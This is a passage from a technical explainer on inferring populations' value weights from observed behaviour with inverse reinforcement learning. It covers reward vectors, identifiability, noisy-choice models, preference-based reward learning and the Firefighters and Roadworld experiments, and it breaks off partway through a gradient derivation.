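# Inferring the value systems of a population from observed behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning

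## Values, reward vectors and the problem of reading values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour, such as the routes a driver takes through a city. An IRL method looks for a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, under which the behaviour makes sense as an attempt (good or bad) to score highly. Engineers use IRL mostly to teach robots by demonstration, but a newer and much smaller line of work uses it to infer human values. The people of one city may agree about what makes a trip quick, comfortable or clean and still take different roads, because they weigh speed, comfort and clean air differently. Their choices are therefore evidence of how they weigh these values.

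Much of this work comes from Andrés Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues in Madrid. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) sets out the problem for individual agents and illustrates it with a car trip. In its model, a value is a label, such as "efficiency", that has no meaning until someone supplies a way of scoring things by it.

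### Two routes across a city

A driver can go through the city centre or take the highway. The efficiency score is the negative of the travel time, and the sustainability score is the negative of the fuel consumption, so scores closer to zero are better. The city route is a little quicker, but congestion makes the car burn far more fuel.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total, with efficiency counted twice |
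|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

A driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability would score the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway at 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. This driver therefore takes the highway, even though it is slower and the driver cares most about speed. The highway is 0.3 worse on efficiency, which doubles to 0.6 when weighted, but 0.8 better on sustainability. A weighting therefore differs from a strict order of priority, under which the driver would compare travel times first and consider fuel only to break a tie. The city route scores higher only if efficiency counts more than 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, times as much as sustainability.

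That figure depends on the units. If the travel times are converted from hours to minutes and the fuel scores are left alone, the efficiency scores become −108 and −126. The same two-to-one weighting then gives −218 for the city and −253.2 for the highway, so the driver's choice flips although nothing about the driver or the roads has changed. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn about this problem. In their road-network experiments, they divide each score by the size of the worst path's score, which puts the values on similar scales. This is a sensible convention, but others are possible, and "twice as important" has no definite meaning until someone chooses one.

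### States, rewards and weights

A real trip is a sequence of smaller choices, one at each junction. The standard model for such a sequence is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and dynamics, which are the probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to each next state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. On the road map, a state is a stretch of road, an action is the choice of the next stretch, and the dynamics involve no chance, though in other settings they do. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that the dynamics can also include the effects of rules. For example, an action that breaks a norm leads to one state if somebody notices and punishes it, and to another if nobody does.

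A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and the actions taken in them, $\tau = ((s_0,a_0),\dots,(s_n,a_n))$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state, and a trajectory's return is the sum of these numbers along it.

An ordinary decision process has one reward function. To represent several values, the model uses a reward vector, with one reward function per value:

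$$\mathbf{R}(s,a) = \big(R_{v_1}(s,a), \dots, R_{v_m}(s,a)\big)$$

Each component of the reward vector scores how far an action in a state promotes one value. Adding it up along a trajectory gives the trajectory's alignment with that value, $A_{v_i}(\tau) = \sum_t R_{v_i}(s_t,a_t)$. For the city route, adding up the travel times and fuel costs of all the streets gives the pair (−1.8, −2.0). The alignments for all the values together make up the grounding, which is the meaning given to those values in this environment.

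What differs from person to person is the value weights. Agent $j$ has a list $W_j = (w_1,\dots,w_m)$ of non-negative numbers that sum to one, and these turn the reward vector into a single personal reward function:

$$R_j(s,a) = W_j \cdot \mathbf{R}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, R_{v_i}(s,a)$$

The two-to-one driver has weights (2/3, 1/3). The routes score about −1.87 and −1.80, a third of the earlier totals, and the highway still scores higher. The agent's value system is the ranking of trajectories by their weighted totals, with ties allowed.

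Because a value system is a ranking, many different weightings can express the same one. If the two routes were the only ones available, every efficiency weight below 8/11 (about 0.73) would rank the highway first, and even unlimited observations of a perfectly consistent driver could not distinguish those weights. The driver's choices between other pairs of routes, with different trade-offs between time and fuel, narrow the range. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore require only that the learned function rank trajectories as the agent does.

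### Why behaviour underdetermines rewards

Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first well-known methods for solving it. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and asked which reward functions would make it so, first when the whole policy is known and then in the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of trajectories.

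Copying behaviour without learning the reward behind it gives little guidance in new situations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. Learning to "turn right at this intersection" doesn't tell it what to do at an intersection the expert never visited. But if it learns that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route anywhere.

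Observed behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any driver's behaviour. Less trivially, if someone always picks a from options a, b and c, any reward that ranks a highest fits, and the observer learns nothing about whether b ranks above c. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell's 1998 paper with the observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and proposed a heuristic, which is to prefer, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by as much as possible. This selects a reward, but nothing guarantees that it is the one the agent really has.

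Dropping the assumption of perfect optimality helps, since a person who sometimes picks b and rarely picks c reveals something about both, but it does not remove the problem. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers one model of optimal behaviour and two of noisy behaviour, and under all three a whole set of rewards, the "feasible set", fits any given policy. Under one standard noisy model, behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential, a number attached to each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to econometric work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. On the road map, we could attach an arbitrary number to every stretch of road, and add to the reward of each move the number at its end minus the number at its start. Between a fixed origin and a fixed destination, these additions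 sum to the same constant on every route, so they change no choices and cannot be detected from them.

Fixing the reward vector beforehand makes the task far smaller, because the observer searches only over the weights rather than over every possible reward function. With two values, that leaves one unknown number. Requiring the weights to sum to one also rules out the all-zero reward, unless every value scores zero everywhere. A range of weights can still fit the same choices, as in the two-route example, and the inferred weights are reliable only if the reward vector is right.

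### Choice with noise

Real drivers are not perfectly consistent, and a single odd trip should not rule out a weighting altogether. The usual fix is to let the probability of an option grow with the exponential of its return:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta R_j(\tau)\big)}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp\big(\beta R_j(\tau')\big)}$$

Here $R_j(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$ under agent $j$'s reward, and the sum runs over all available trajectories. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent chooses the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the agent picks at random. The driver with weights (2/3, 1/3), whose two routes differ in return by about 0.07, takes the highway on 52% of trips at $\beta = 1$, 66% at $\beta = 10$ and 97% at $\beta = 50$. When the dynamics involve chance, an agent cannot pick a whole trajectory, so the same rule applies to single actions, with the return replaced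 by the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing from there.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the Boltzmann model the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning and derives its exponential form from a few axioms, using an argument that goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. Suppose the odds of choosing a over b depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of the other options, and that better options are always likelier. With three options, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c. Adding two differences in value must therefore multiply the odds, and only an exponential does that. Pitis offers the axioms as a standard for how artificial agents should choose, which does not show that people choose this way.

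The rule breaks down when options resemble each other, because the menu condition then fails. Suppose the map lists the highway twice, once for each of two neighbouring on-ramps. At $\beta = 10$ the city route's share drops from 34% to 20%, although the driver has gained no real alternative. Such cases are common because road networks contain many nearly identical routes.

$\beta$ can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards, because the two always appear multiplied together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses utility in a fixed unit of game tokens, so that $\beta$ means the same thing in every game. Here, weights that sum to one similarly fix the scale, provided the reward vector stays the same.

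A harder problem is telling noise from preference. A driver who takes the highway on 66% of trips might have weights (2/3, 1/3) and $\beta = 10$, but equal weights and $\beta$ of about 2.7 predict the same share. In the second case, the driver prefers the highway more strongly but chooses more noisily. Trips between other places, where time and fuel trade off differently, can separate the two explanations, as long as choices follow the exponential rule and $\beta$ stays constant. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that $\beta$ is commonly treated as a fixed constant and argues that it should vary with context. Errors that do not follow the rule at all, such as systematic biases, are a worse problem.

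### What the model assumes about people

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues state three assumptions. The first is that alignment is additive, meaning that a trajectory's score on a value is the sum of its steps' scores. This suits travel time and fuel very well, but it suits comfort less well if a passenger remembers only the worst moment of the ride.

Second, they assume that values combine linearly, with non-negative weights. Linearity means that a gain on one value can always make up for a loss on another at a constant rate of exchange. Non-negative weights mean that an agent can be indifferent to a value but cannot want to see it demoted. The authors call this assumption strict, and it excludes some value systems that people might hold.

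The third assumption is that agents choose mainly by their values, with other considerations entering only to break ties. Taken literally, this describes a maximiser with no noise, but the method for recovering weights builds on the exponential rule, and the simulated firefighters in one of the two test environments also use it. The authors acknowledge that much psychological work describes moral judgement as fast and intuitive, with little weighing of alternatives. They hypothesise that the model can reproduce the outcomes of human deliberation even if it gets the process wrong. Both test environments are simulations, and the authors leave testing this hypothesis on real cases to future work.

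A further assumption, and the most important one for comparing people, is that the population shares a grounding. This means that everyone understands "sustainability" in roughly the same way and differs only in how much weight they give it. The assumption fails if, for example, one driver takes sustainability to mean burning little fuel and another takes it to mean keeping traffic noise away from homes. Even if both care about it equally, an observer who scores sustainability by fuel use will see the second driver make detours that burn more fuel and conclude that this driver hardly cares, mistaking a difference in meaning for a difference in weights.

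Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that people can mean different things by the same value. Fairness, for example, can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of the workload. But they argue that some fields have agreed meanings, and their main example is medicine, with principles such as autonomy and beneficence. The companion paper by Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, slightly relaxes the assumption of agreed meanings by letting individuals differ in their groundings, so long as one social grounding comes close to all of them. It lets the weights vary a great deal. As evidence that they do, it cites the World Values Survey, in which people from different countries give different answers.

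### Where the task sits in value inference

In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) divide value inference into three steps. Value identification determines which values matter in a given context, value systems estimation determines how each person prioritises them, and aggregation combines the individual value systems into one for the society. They prefer to start from behaviour rather than questionnaires because, they argue, people asked directly about their values tend to give incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match what they do.

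IRL belongs to the estimation step. The scheme has no separate step for learning the reward vector, which defines what each value means in a given environment, and Holgado-Sánchez's group adds one. They also depart from the scheme's last step by describing a society with a shared grounding and several value systems, one for each group, as their earlier paper *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) already did for one-off choices. In the two-route example, if half the drivers put a weight of 0.9 on efficiency and the other half 0.1, the average of 0.5 describes nobody, and using it would send everyone down the highway, although half of them would rather go through the city. Liscio and colleagues had themselves suggested looking for several consensuses where people cluster in this way.

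They are much less confident, though, that computation on behavioural data alone can identify people's values. People's values are often implicit even to themselves, and their priorities shift with context. Someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. So they want software to use the reasons people give as well as their actions, and to go back and ask when an estimate looks odd, since the list of values may have missed something the person cares about. Such a gap can't be detected from the weights alone. A driver who picks roads for the scenery would still be assigned weights on efficiency and sustainability, because the weights have to sum to one over the values listed in the first step.

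## Learning what each value means in a given environment

Value weights are meaningful only alongside a reward vector, which someone has to supply. This is easy for efficiency on a road map, where travel time is already a number, but there is no such number for a firefighter's professionalism. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore learn a reward function for each value from examples, a step they call value grounding learning, before turning to the weights.

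### Why expert demonstrations are not enough

Recorded trips from an expert driving as sustainably as possible are not enough for IRL to learn what sustainability means, because they cover only the best option. As the previous section noted, if an expert always picks a, the choices do not show how the expert ranks b and c.

This gap does little harm when a robot only has to copy the expert, since the robot will also pick a. It matters in a reward vector because people rarely pursue one value alone. Suppose the true sustainability scores are 0 for a, −1 for b and −5 for c, while the learned scores are 0, −5 and −1. Both sets fit the expert's observed choices. If a driver in a hurry rules out a because it is slow, and b and c are equally fast, the driver should take b according to the true scores, but the learned scores favour c.

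*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019) proves that a reward learned from experts alone may miss negative aspects of the true reward. It proposes adding records of less skilled people, for example GPS traces from both good and bad taxi drivers looking for passengers.

In pairwise comparison, a judge says how two trajectories compare on one named value. Neither trajectory has to be good.

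### From comparisons to a reward function

Learning from such judgements requires a rule that connects them to rewards. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that trajectory $\tau$ beats trajectory $\tau'$ as

$$p(\tau \succ \tau') = \frac{\exp R(\tau)}{\exp R(\tau) + \exp R(\tau')} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(R(\tau) - R(\tau'))\big)}$$

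This is the exponential rule from the previous section with two options and $\beta = 1$. The probability depends only on the difference between the two returns, as the right-hand form shows. The city route's return is 0.3 higher than the highway's on efficiency, which gives the city route a probability of 0.57. On sustainability its return is 0.8 lower, which gives 0.31.

Each value has its own dataset. An entry consists of two trajectories and a label $y$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the first trajectory is far better on that value, 0 that the second is, and 0.5 that they are equal. A neural network reads the features of each state and action, such as the fuel that a stretch of road costs, and outputs a reward. The algorithm adds up these rewards along both trajectories, puts the two sums into the Bradley-Terry formula to get a prediction $p$, and measures the error with the cross-entropy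 loss, averaged over the dataset:

$$L = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

The loss for a pair is lowest when $p = y$, and its slope with respect to the predicted difference in returns is $p - y$. An untrained network that scores both routes the same predicts 0.5. If the label for efficiency is 0.57, the slope is −0.07, so training raises the city route's score relative to the highway's until the difference reaches 0.3. The loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.682, because cross-entropy never reaches zero for an intermediate label, so a loss well above zero does not indicate a bad fit here.

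### Why the labels are graded

Christiano and colleagues made this method well known in 2017 by using it to train policies from human comparisons. Their judges said only which of two short clips was better, and the Bradley-Terry probability represented how often a judge would choose each one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the same formula, but they interpret 0.57 as a measure of how much better the city route is rather than as a frequency.

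They need this measure because they will later use the weights to trade one value against another. Suppose the judges say only that the city route is better on efficiency and the highway better on sustainability. A reward vector that sets both gaps to 1 fits every judgement. With those gaps, the driver from the previous section, who weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability, gains 2 from the city route's speed and loses 1 from its fuel use, and so takes the city route. With the true gaps of 0.3 for efficiency and 0.8 for sustainability, the same driver would gain 0.6 and lose 0.8, and so takes the highway.

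Training on plain labels can also inflate the gaps between returns. If every label is 0 or 1 and the judgements are consistent, the loss keeps falling as the network pushes the returns further apart. The size of the learned rewards then depends on when training stops, or on limits the designer has built into the network. Inconsistent judges would supply some information about size, since they disagree more often over close calls. But their disagreement measures how easily people confuse two trajectories, and people may rarely confuse trajectories that differ only slightly. Nearly everyone can tell, for example, that 1.8 hours is shorter than 2.1.

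Graded labels are harder to collect. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking people to rate each trajectory on a scale from 1 to some maximum, and using the ratings in the formula in place of the true returns. Ratings of 4 and 3 would give a label of 0.73. This treats each step on the rating scale as one unit of reward, so every step must represent the same difference. It also avoids asking people for the label directly, which they could not report reliably for large differences, since a gap of 5 between two returns gives a label of 0.993 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995.

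### What exact comparisons guarantee

Three propositions describe what the method recovers under ideal conditions. They all assume that the labels are exact, the network can represent the true reward, and training finds the lowest possible loss.

According to the first result, the learned return of every compared trajectory equals its true return plus the same constant $C$. At the lowest loss, every predicted probability matches its label. Since the probability depends only on the difference in returns, the learned difference between any two compared trajectories matches the true one. If $\tau_1$ has been compared with $\tau_2$ and $\tau_2$ with $\tau_3$, the learned difference between $\tau_1$ and $\tau_3$ is also correct. The result therefore requires a chain of comparisons linking all the trajectories. If judges compare city routes only with city routes and country routes only with country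 routes, each group gets its own constant and the method cannot rank one group against the other.

The constant does not change how trajectories of equal length rank. If all trajectories have 50 steps, for example, adding 0.1 to the reward of every step raises each return by 5, so comparing the trajectories cannot reveal the change. The constant becomes a problem only if someone later uses the rewards to rank trajectories of different lengths.

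The second proposition concerns mixtures of values. Write $\mathbf{R}(\tau)$ for the vector of true returns, one per value, and $\hat{\mathbf{R}}(\tau)$ for the learned ones. If

$$\mathbf{R}(\tau) = b\,\hat{\mathbf{R}}(\tau) + \mathbf{K}, \qquad b > 0$$

for every trajectory, then both vectors rank the trajectories identically under every linear weighting. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call such groundings equivalent. The proof takes the weighted sum of both sides. The weighted total is then multiplied by a positive number and shifted by the same amount for every trajectory, and neither operation changes an order.

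$\mathbf{K}$ is a vector, so each value may have its own shift, but $b$ is a single number that all the values share. The table below shows why this matters by altering the two routes' returns in three ways and applying the weights (2/3, 1/3) each time.

| Returns used | City (efficiency, sustainability) | Highway (efficiency, sustainability) | City total | Highway total | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
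| True | −1.8, −2.0 | −2.1, −1.2 | −1.87 | −1.80 | Highway |
| Efficiency +1, sustainability −3 | −0.8, −5.0 | −1.1, −4.2 | −2.20 | −2.13 | Highway |
| Both doubled | −3.6, −4.0 | −4.2, −2.4 | −3.73 | −3.60 | Highway |
| Only efficiency doubled | −3.6, −2.0 | −4.2, −1.2 | −3.07 | −3.20 | City |

In the last row, each value taken separately still ranks the routes correctly, so the error appears only when the values are combined. Exact labels prevent this error because they fix every difference in returns, which forces $b = 1$ for all values. Ratings do not prevent it, because judges may use the whole scale for every value. They would then give trajectories that barely differ in comfort the same range of scores as trajectories that differ enormously in fuel use.

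An observer can still predict behaviour despite uneven stretching, because the inferred weights can compensate for it. In the last row, equal weights would restore the true ranking. But the observer would then report that the driver cares equally about both values, when by the original measure the driver cares twice as much about efficiency. Comparisons between people are more reliable, because everyone's ratio of efficiency weight to sustainability weight shrinks by the same factor. An observer could therefore still tell which of two drivers cares relatively more about efficiency.

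The first two propositions don't cover trajectories that nobody has compared. The third does when the reward is a weighted sum of $p$ features of each state and action. In that case, comparisons among $p + 1$ trajectories are enough to recover the reward exactly for every state and action, provided the trajectories differ from one another in enough independent ways. Formally, the matrix whose rows are the trajectories' feature totals, each followed by a 1, must have full rank.

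With time and fuel as the features, three trajectories can be enough to identify the reward. Suppose that efficiency is the negative of time, and add to the city route (time 1.8, fuel 2.0) and the highway (2.1, 1.2) a third route with time 2.4 and fuel 0.4. This third route is a bad choice because each step from one route to the next adds 0.3 to the time and subtracts 0.8 from the fuel, so the comparisons cannot separate the two features. A reward of 0.375 per unit of fuel burned fits all the comparisons. It gives the routes 0.75, 0.45 and 0.15, which are the true returns plus 2.55, as expected from the first proposition, yet it equates efficiency with burning fuel. If the third route uses 1.0 units of fuel, this reward no longer fits and only the true one does.

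Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that accidental correlations in the training data could attach the wrong attribute to a value. They also accept that in practice nobody knows whether a reward is linear or which trajectories to pick, so real datasets would have to be much larger than $p + 1$.

### Two test environments

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues test the method in two simulated environments where the true reward vector is known. In Firefighters, an agent deals with a fire in a high-rise building. Its 1,200 states combine the intensity of the fire, the number of people present, whether the equipment is ready, how well the agent knows the building, the agent's health and the floor. The agent has seven actions: the five in the table and moving up or down a floor. The two values are professionalism, which means following good firefighting practice, and proximity, which means saving as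 many lives as possible even at high risk.

| Action | Condition | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate occupants | People present | 1, minus 0.2 per level of fire intensity, minus 0.1 if knowledge is good | 1.0 |
| Contain fire | Fire burning | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Suppress fire aggressively | Fire burning, equipment ready | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Suppress fire aggressively | Fire burning, equipment not ready | 0.3 | 0.5 |
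| Prepare equipment | Equipment not ready | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Update knowledge | Knowledge poor | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Pointless actions, such as evacuating an empty floor, score −1 on both values, as does any action that incapacitates the firefighter. Changing floors normally scores 0.

One entry in the table looks like a mistake. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe evacuating people as less professional when the agent knows little about the building, but the formula subtracts 0.1 when the agent knows it well. This doesn't affect the experiment, which tests only whether a network can recover the rules as written, but it illustrates how easily a hand-written reward can depart from the value it is supposed to express.

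The other environment, Roadworld, applies the previous section's road-map model to part of the Shanghai network, with 714 directed road segments as its states. Fuel consumption and travel time again determine sustainability and efficiency, and a third value, comfort, is the negative of a discomfort cost that rises on faster roads. The map is real, but the costs are not measurements, and the experiment doesn't use Shanghai drivers' choices. Each road type has fixed costs per unit of length, so over the same distance a primary road has 30 times the discomfort of a residential street and takes about a fifth of the time.

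### How closely the learned rewards matched

To produce trajectories for comparison, the researchers used simulated agents that pursued one value but took a random action 80% of the time. This randomness produced many mediocre and bad trajectories, which expert demonstrations lack. In Firefighters they drew 10,000 pairs per value from a pool of 9,000 trajectories, and in Roadworld 7,000 pairs from a pool of 2,500. They computed the labels from the true rewards and chose the pairs so that a chain of comparisons linked them. They trained for 200 iterations per value and repeated every experiment ten times with different random seeds.

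They then drew 1,000 random pairs of trajectories and checked whether the learned and true reward vectors ranked each pair the same way under a range of weightings, treating returns within 0.04 of each other as tied. In Firefighters, the average agreement was 98.7% with all the weight on proximity and 99.5% with all of it on professionalism. Agreement for the mixed weightings fell within the same range, which is more important because unevenly scaled rewards would cause errors when values are mixed. In Roadworld, agreement was 100% for all ten weightings.

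Roadworld was easy because the true reward for each value was already one of the network's inputs. The network received three numbers for each road segment, the negatives of its fuel, discomfort and time costs. It was a single linear layer whose three weights had to be non-negative and sum to one, so learning what sustainability means only required putting all the weight on fuel. The third proposition implies that, with three features, four well-chosen trajectories could have been enough.

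Firefighters is the more informative test because the network, which had three hidden layers, had to learn rules that depend on context. For example, preparing equipment is professional only if it isn't ready yet. However, the network's output function confined the rewards to between −1 and 1, the range of the true rewards, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues credit this for the match in scale. Someone learning what professionalism means to real firefighters would not know the right range in advance.

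The labels are a bigger simplification. They contain no error and come from the same formula that appears in the loss, so the experiments test the optimisation and the coverage of the data but not human judgement. At one minute each, 10,000 comparisons for a single value would take people about 167 hours. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues name the limited supply of human judgements as a drawback of the approach. Their group has used real data, with plain better-or-worse comparisons, only for one-off choices. Using real judges would also require combining many people's views of what a value means, which a later section discusses.

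### Learning the reward vector from trajectories alone

Earlier researchers tried to avoid the comparisons by extracting several reward functions from the behaviour of several experts. If each expert's reward is a different mixture of the same few components, then enough experts might reveal the components. Kishikawa and Arai (2021), in *Multi-Objective Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, took this approach. They ran IRL separately for each expert and arranged the results in a matrix $\mathbf{M}$, with a row per expert and a column per state and action. They then looked for two smaller matrices with no negative entries whose product comes close to it:

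$$\mathbf{M} \approx \mathbf{W}\mathbf{H}$$

Each row of $\mathbf{W}$ holds one expert's weights, and each row of $\mathbf{H}$ is the reward function for one objective.

The method requires trajectories sorted by expert and experts whose priorities differ, but no judgements about any value. As a result, the components have no names and may not correspond to any value at all. Suppose one driver has weights (3/4, 1/4) on efficiency and sustainability and another has (1/4, 3/4). Splitting their rewards into efficiency and sustainability reproduces the matrix exactly, but so does treating each driver's own mixed reward as an objective, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The weights are non-negative and sum to one in both cases, and nothing in the matrix favours the first split, even though the second makes each driver appear to pursue a single objective.

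Later versions removed other restrictions. *Reward Matrix Decomposition for Multi-Objective Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from 2022, estimates weights and rewards together but still constrains the weights. Kishikawa's *2022 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* describes using gradient descent to drop the non-negativity requirement. A further version trains two neural networks together, one to output the component rewards and the other to output each expert's weights, so it no longer needs separate IRL runs. Kishikawa also replaced the weighted sum with a learned rule for combining the components, though the components remain unnamed in all of these versions.

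The same holds for *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which models the choices of many agents with a small number $k$ of shared functions and converts each function into a reward. This saves computing time because the slow step runs $k$ times instead of once per agent. With 128 agents, the method was up to 13 times faster than fitting each one separately. It also combines data across agents, so no single agent has to visit every state. However, the observer must assume that a few functions capture everyone's choices. The observer must also know in advance the average reward of the actions in each state, and this average must be the same for every agent. The shared functions are a convenient basis for calculation, and one can rotate them into different functions and adjust the agents' coefficients to match without changing the fit.

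*MORAL* (2022), by Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, learns one reward component from each expert. For each expert, it uses adversarial IRL to train a policy to imitate the expert while a second network learns to tell the two apart, then derives a reward function from that second network. It divides each reward by the size of the return that the imitating policy earns, to bring the components to similar scales. A person then compares pairs of trajectories, and the method uses the Bradley-Terry model to estimate each component's weight from those comparisons. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead use comparisons to learn the rewards and infer the weights from behaviour.

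Whether a MORAL component can be named after a value depends on the expert it was learned from. In one experiment, an agent on a 6 × 6 grid could use a fire extinguisher or escort six lost people to safety. Peschl and colleagues wrote the reward for firefighting by hand and learned the other from 50 demonstrations by a simulated expert, which they built to care only about the number of people saved. With 25 comparisons, the method found a policy that saved everyone and spent the remaining time on the fire, and 10 were enough for a reasonable compromise. It is reasonable to call the learned component "helping people" because the expert had no other goal. An expert who balanced several values would have produced a component that mixed them all. Peschl and colleagues also prove that, when all the components come from experts, the best policy is the one closest on weighted average to the experts'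 own behaviour. In that case, the weights set how much to imitate each expert rather than how much each value counts.

*Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (Kim, Yoo and Woo, 2024) assumes the favourable case, in which there are two sets of demonstrations, each dominated by a different objective, such as speed or energy efficiency. Its method generates a range of compromises between them. The learned components can mix objectives when the aim is to offer users a choice of driving styles, but measuring values requires each component to represent a single value. If the "energy efficiency" expert also cares a little about speed, the component learned from that expert will include some speed, and a weight on it will not be a weight on energy efficiency alone.

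## Recovering one agent's value weights from its trajectories

Once the observer has the reward vector, it still has to find the weights. In the driving example, these are $w$ for efficiency and $1-w$ for sustainability, so only $w$ is unknown. How precisely behaviour determines $w$ depends on which options the agent had and how consistently it chose among them.

### What perfect choices reveal

Suppose first that the driver never makes a mistake. As the first section showed, taking the highway (−2.1, −1.2) instead of the city route (−1.8, −2.0) means only that $w$ is at most 8/11, or about 0.73. On another trip the same driver picks a route scoring (−1.5, −1.9) over one scoring (−1.7, −1.6). This choice gains 0.2 on efficiency and gives up 0.3 on sustainability, so $0.2w \ge 0.3(1-w)$ and $w$ is at least 0.6.

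Together, the two trips place $w$ between 0.60 and 0.73. The driver's true weight of 2/3 lies in this interval, but so does 0.61, and the trips fit both equally well. A route that gains $e$ on efficiency and loses $s$ on sustainability is worth taking when $w$ exceeds $s/(s+e)$, so a third choice narrows the interval only if this switching point falls inside it. With $e = 0.7$ and $s = 1.3$, the switching point is 0.65, and the driver's decision would rule out the weights on one side of it. If one route is better on both values, every weighting favours it and the choice gives no information about $w$.

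For any number of values, each choice supplies one inequality:

$$W_j \cdot \big(\mathbf{R}(\tau_{\text{chosen}}) - \mathbf{R}(\tau_{\text{rejected}})\big) \ge 0$$

With three values, the possible weightings form a triangle, and each inequality cuts off a piece of it along a straight line. A driver who picks one route out of fifty provides 49 inequalities, most of them redundant.

The interval never shrinks to a point if the environment offers only a limited set of routes. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a standard test game, Convex Deep Sea Treasure, in which an agent loses a point for every step it takes to reach one of ten treasures. Each treasure is the best target for some range of weights, and the ranges meet at "corner weights". If an agent always chooses the same treasure,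 its weight lies somewhere in that treasure's range, and watching it longer doesn't narrow the range. Lu and colleagues therefore count an inferred weight as correct if it falls in the same range as the agent's true weight.

Assuming perfect choice is also risky, because one mistake can lead the observer to a precise but wrong answer. If the driver absent-mindedly takes the city route once, the only weight consistent with all the trips is 8/11, at which the two routes tie.

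### Fitting the weights to noisy choices

The exponential rule from the first section avoids this, because it makes a worse route unlikely without ruling it out. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fit that rule with a form of maximum-entropy IRL, a method that Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. They hold the reward vector fixed and search only over the weights, repeating four steps:

1. Guess the weights $W$ and combine the reward vector into one reward function, $\hat R(s,a) = W \cdot \mathbf{R}(s,a)$.
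2. Compute the policy of an agent that pursues $\hat R$ and chooses by the exponential rule.
3. Compute that policy's visitation counts, $\hat\mu(s,a)$, which are how often it is expected to take each action in each state.
4. Compare them with the observed agent's counts, $\mu(s,a)$, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference.

The second step uses soft value iteration, which works backwards from the end of the trajectory. At each stage it computes

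$$Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

and the policy is $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$. Ordinary value iteration would set $V(s)$ to the largest $Q(s,a)$. The logarithm of summed exponentials is a smoothed version of that maximum, so actions that are nearly as good as the best one keep a substantial probability. The third step runs the policy forwards from the starting states and adds up the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action there.

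Both steps require the dynamics. The observer knows them on a road map but may have to estimate them in other settings. The 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* describes extensions for this case that either sample trajectories or learn a model of the dynamics.

### Why fitting matches average returns

The adjustment in the fourth step follows the gradient of the log-likelihood, the direction in which changing the weights makes the observed trajectories more probable. It is easiest to derive when the dynamics involve no chance. The log-probability of a trajectory under the exponential rule is then

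$$\log P(\tau) = \beta\, W \cdot \mathbf{R}(\tau) - \log \sum_{\tau'} \exp\big(\beta\, W \cdot \mathbf{R}(\tau')\big)$$

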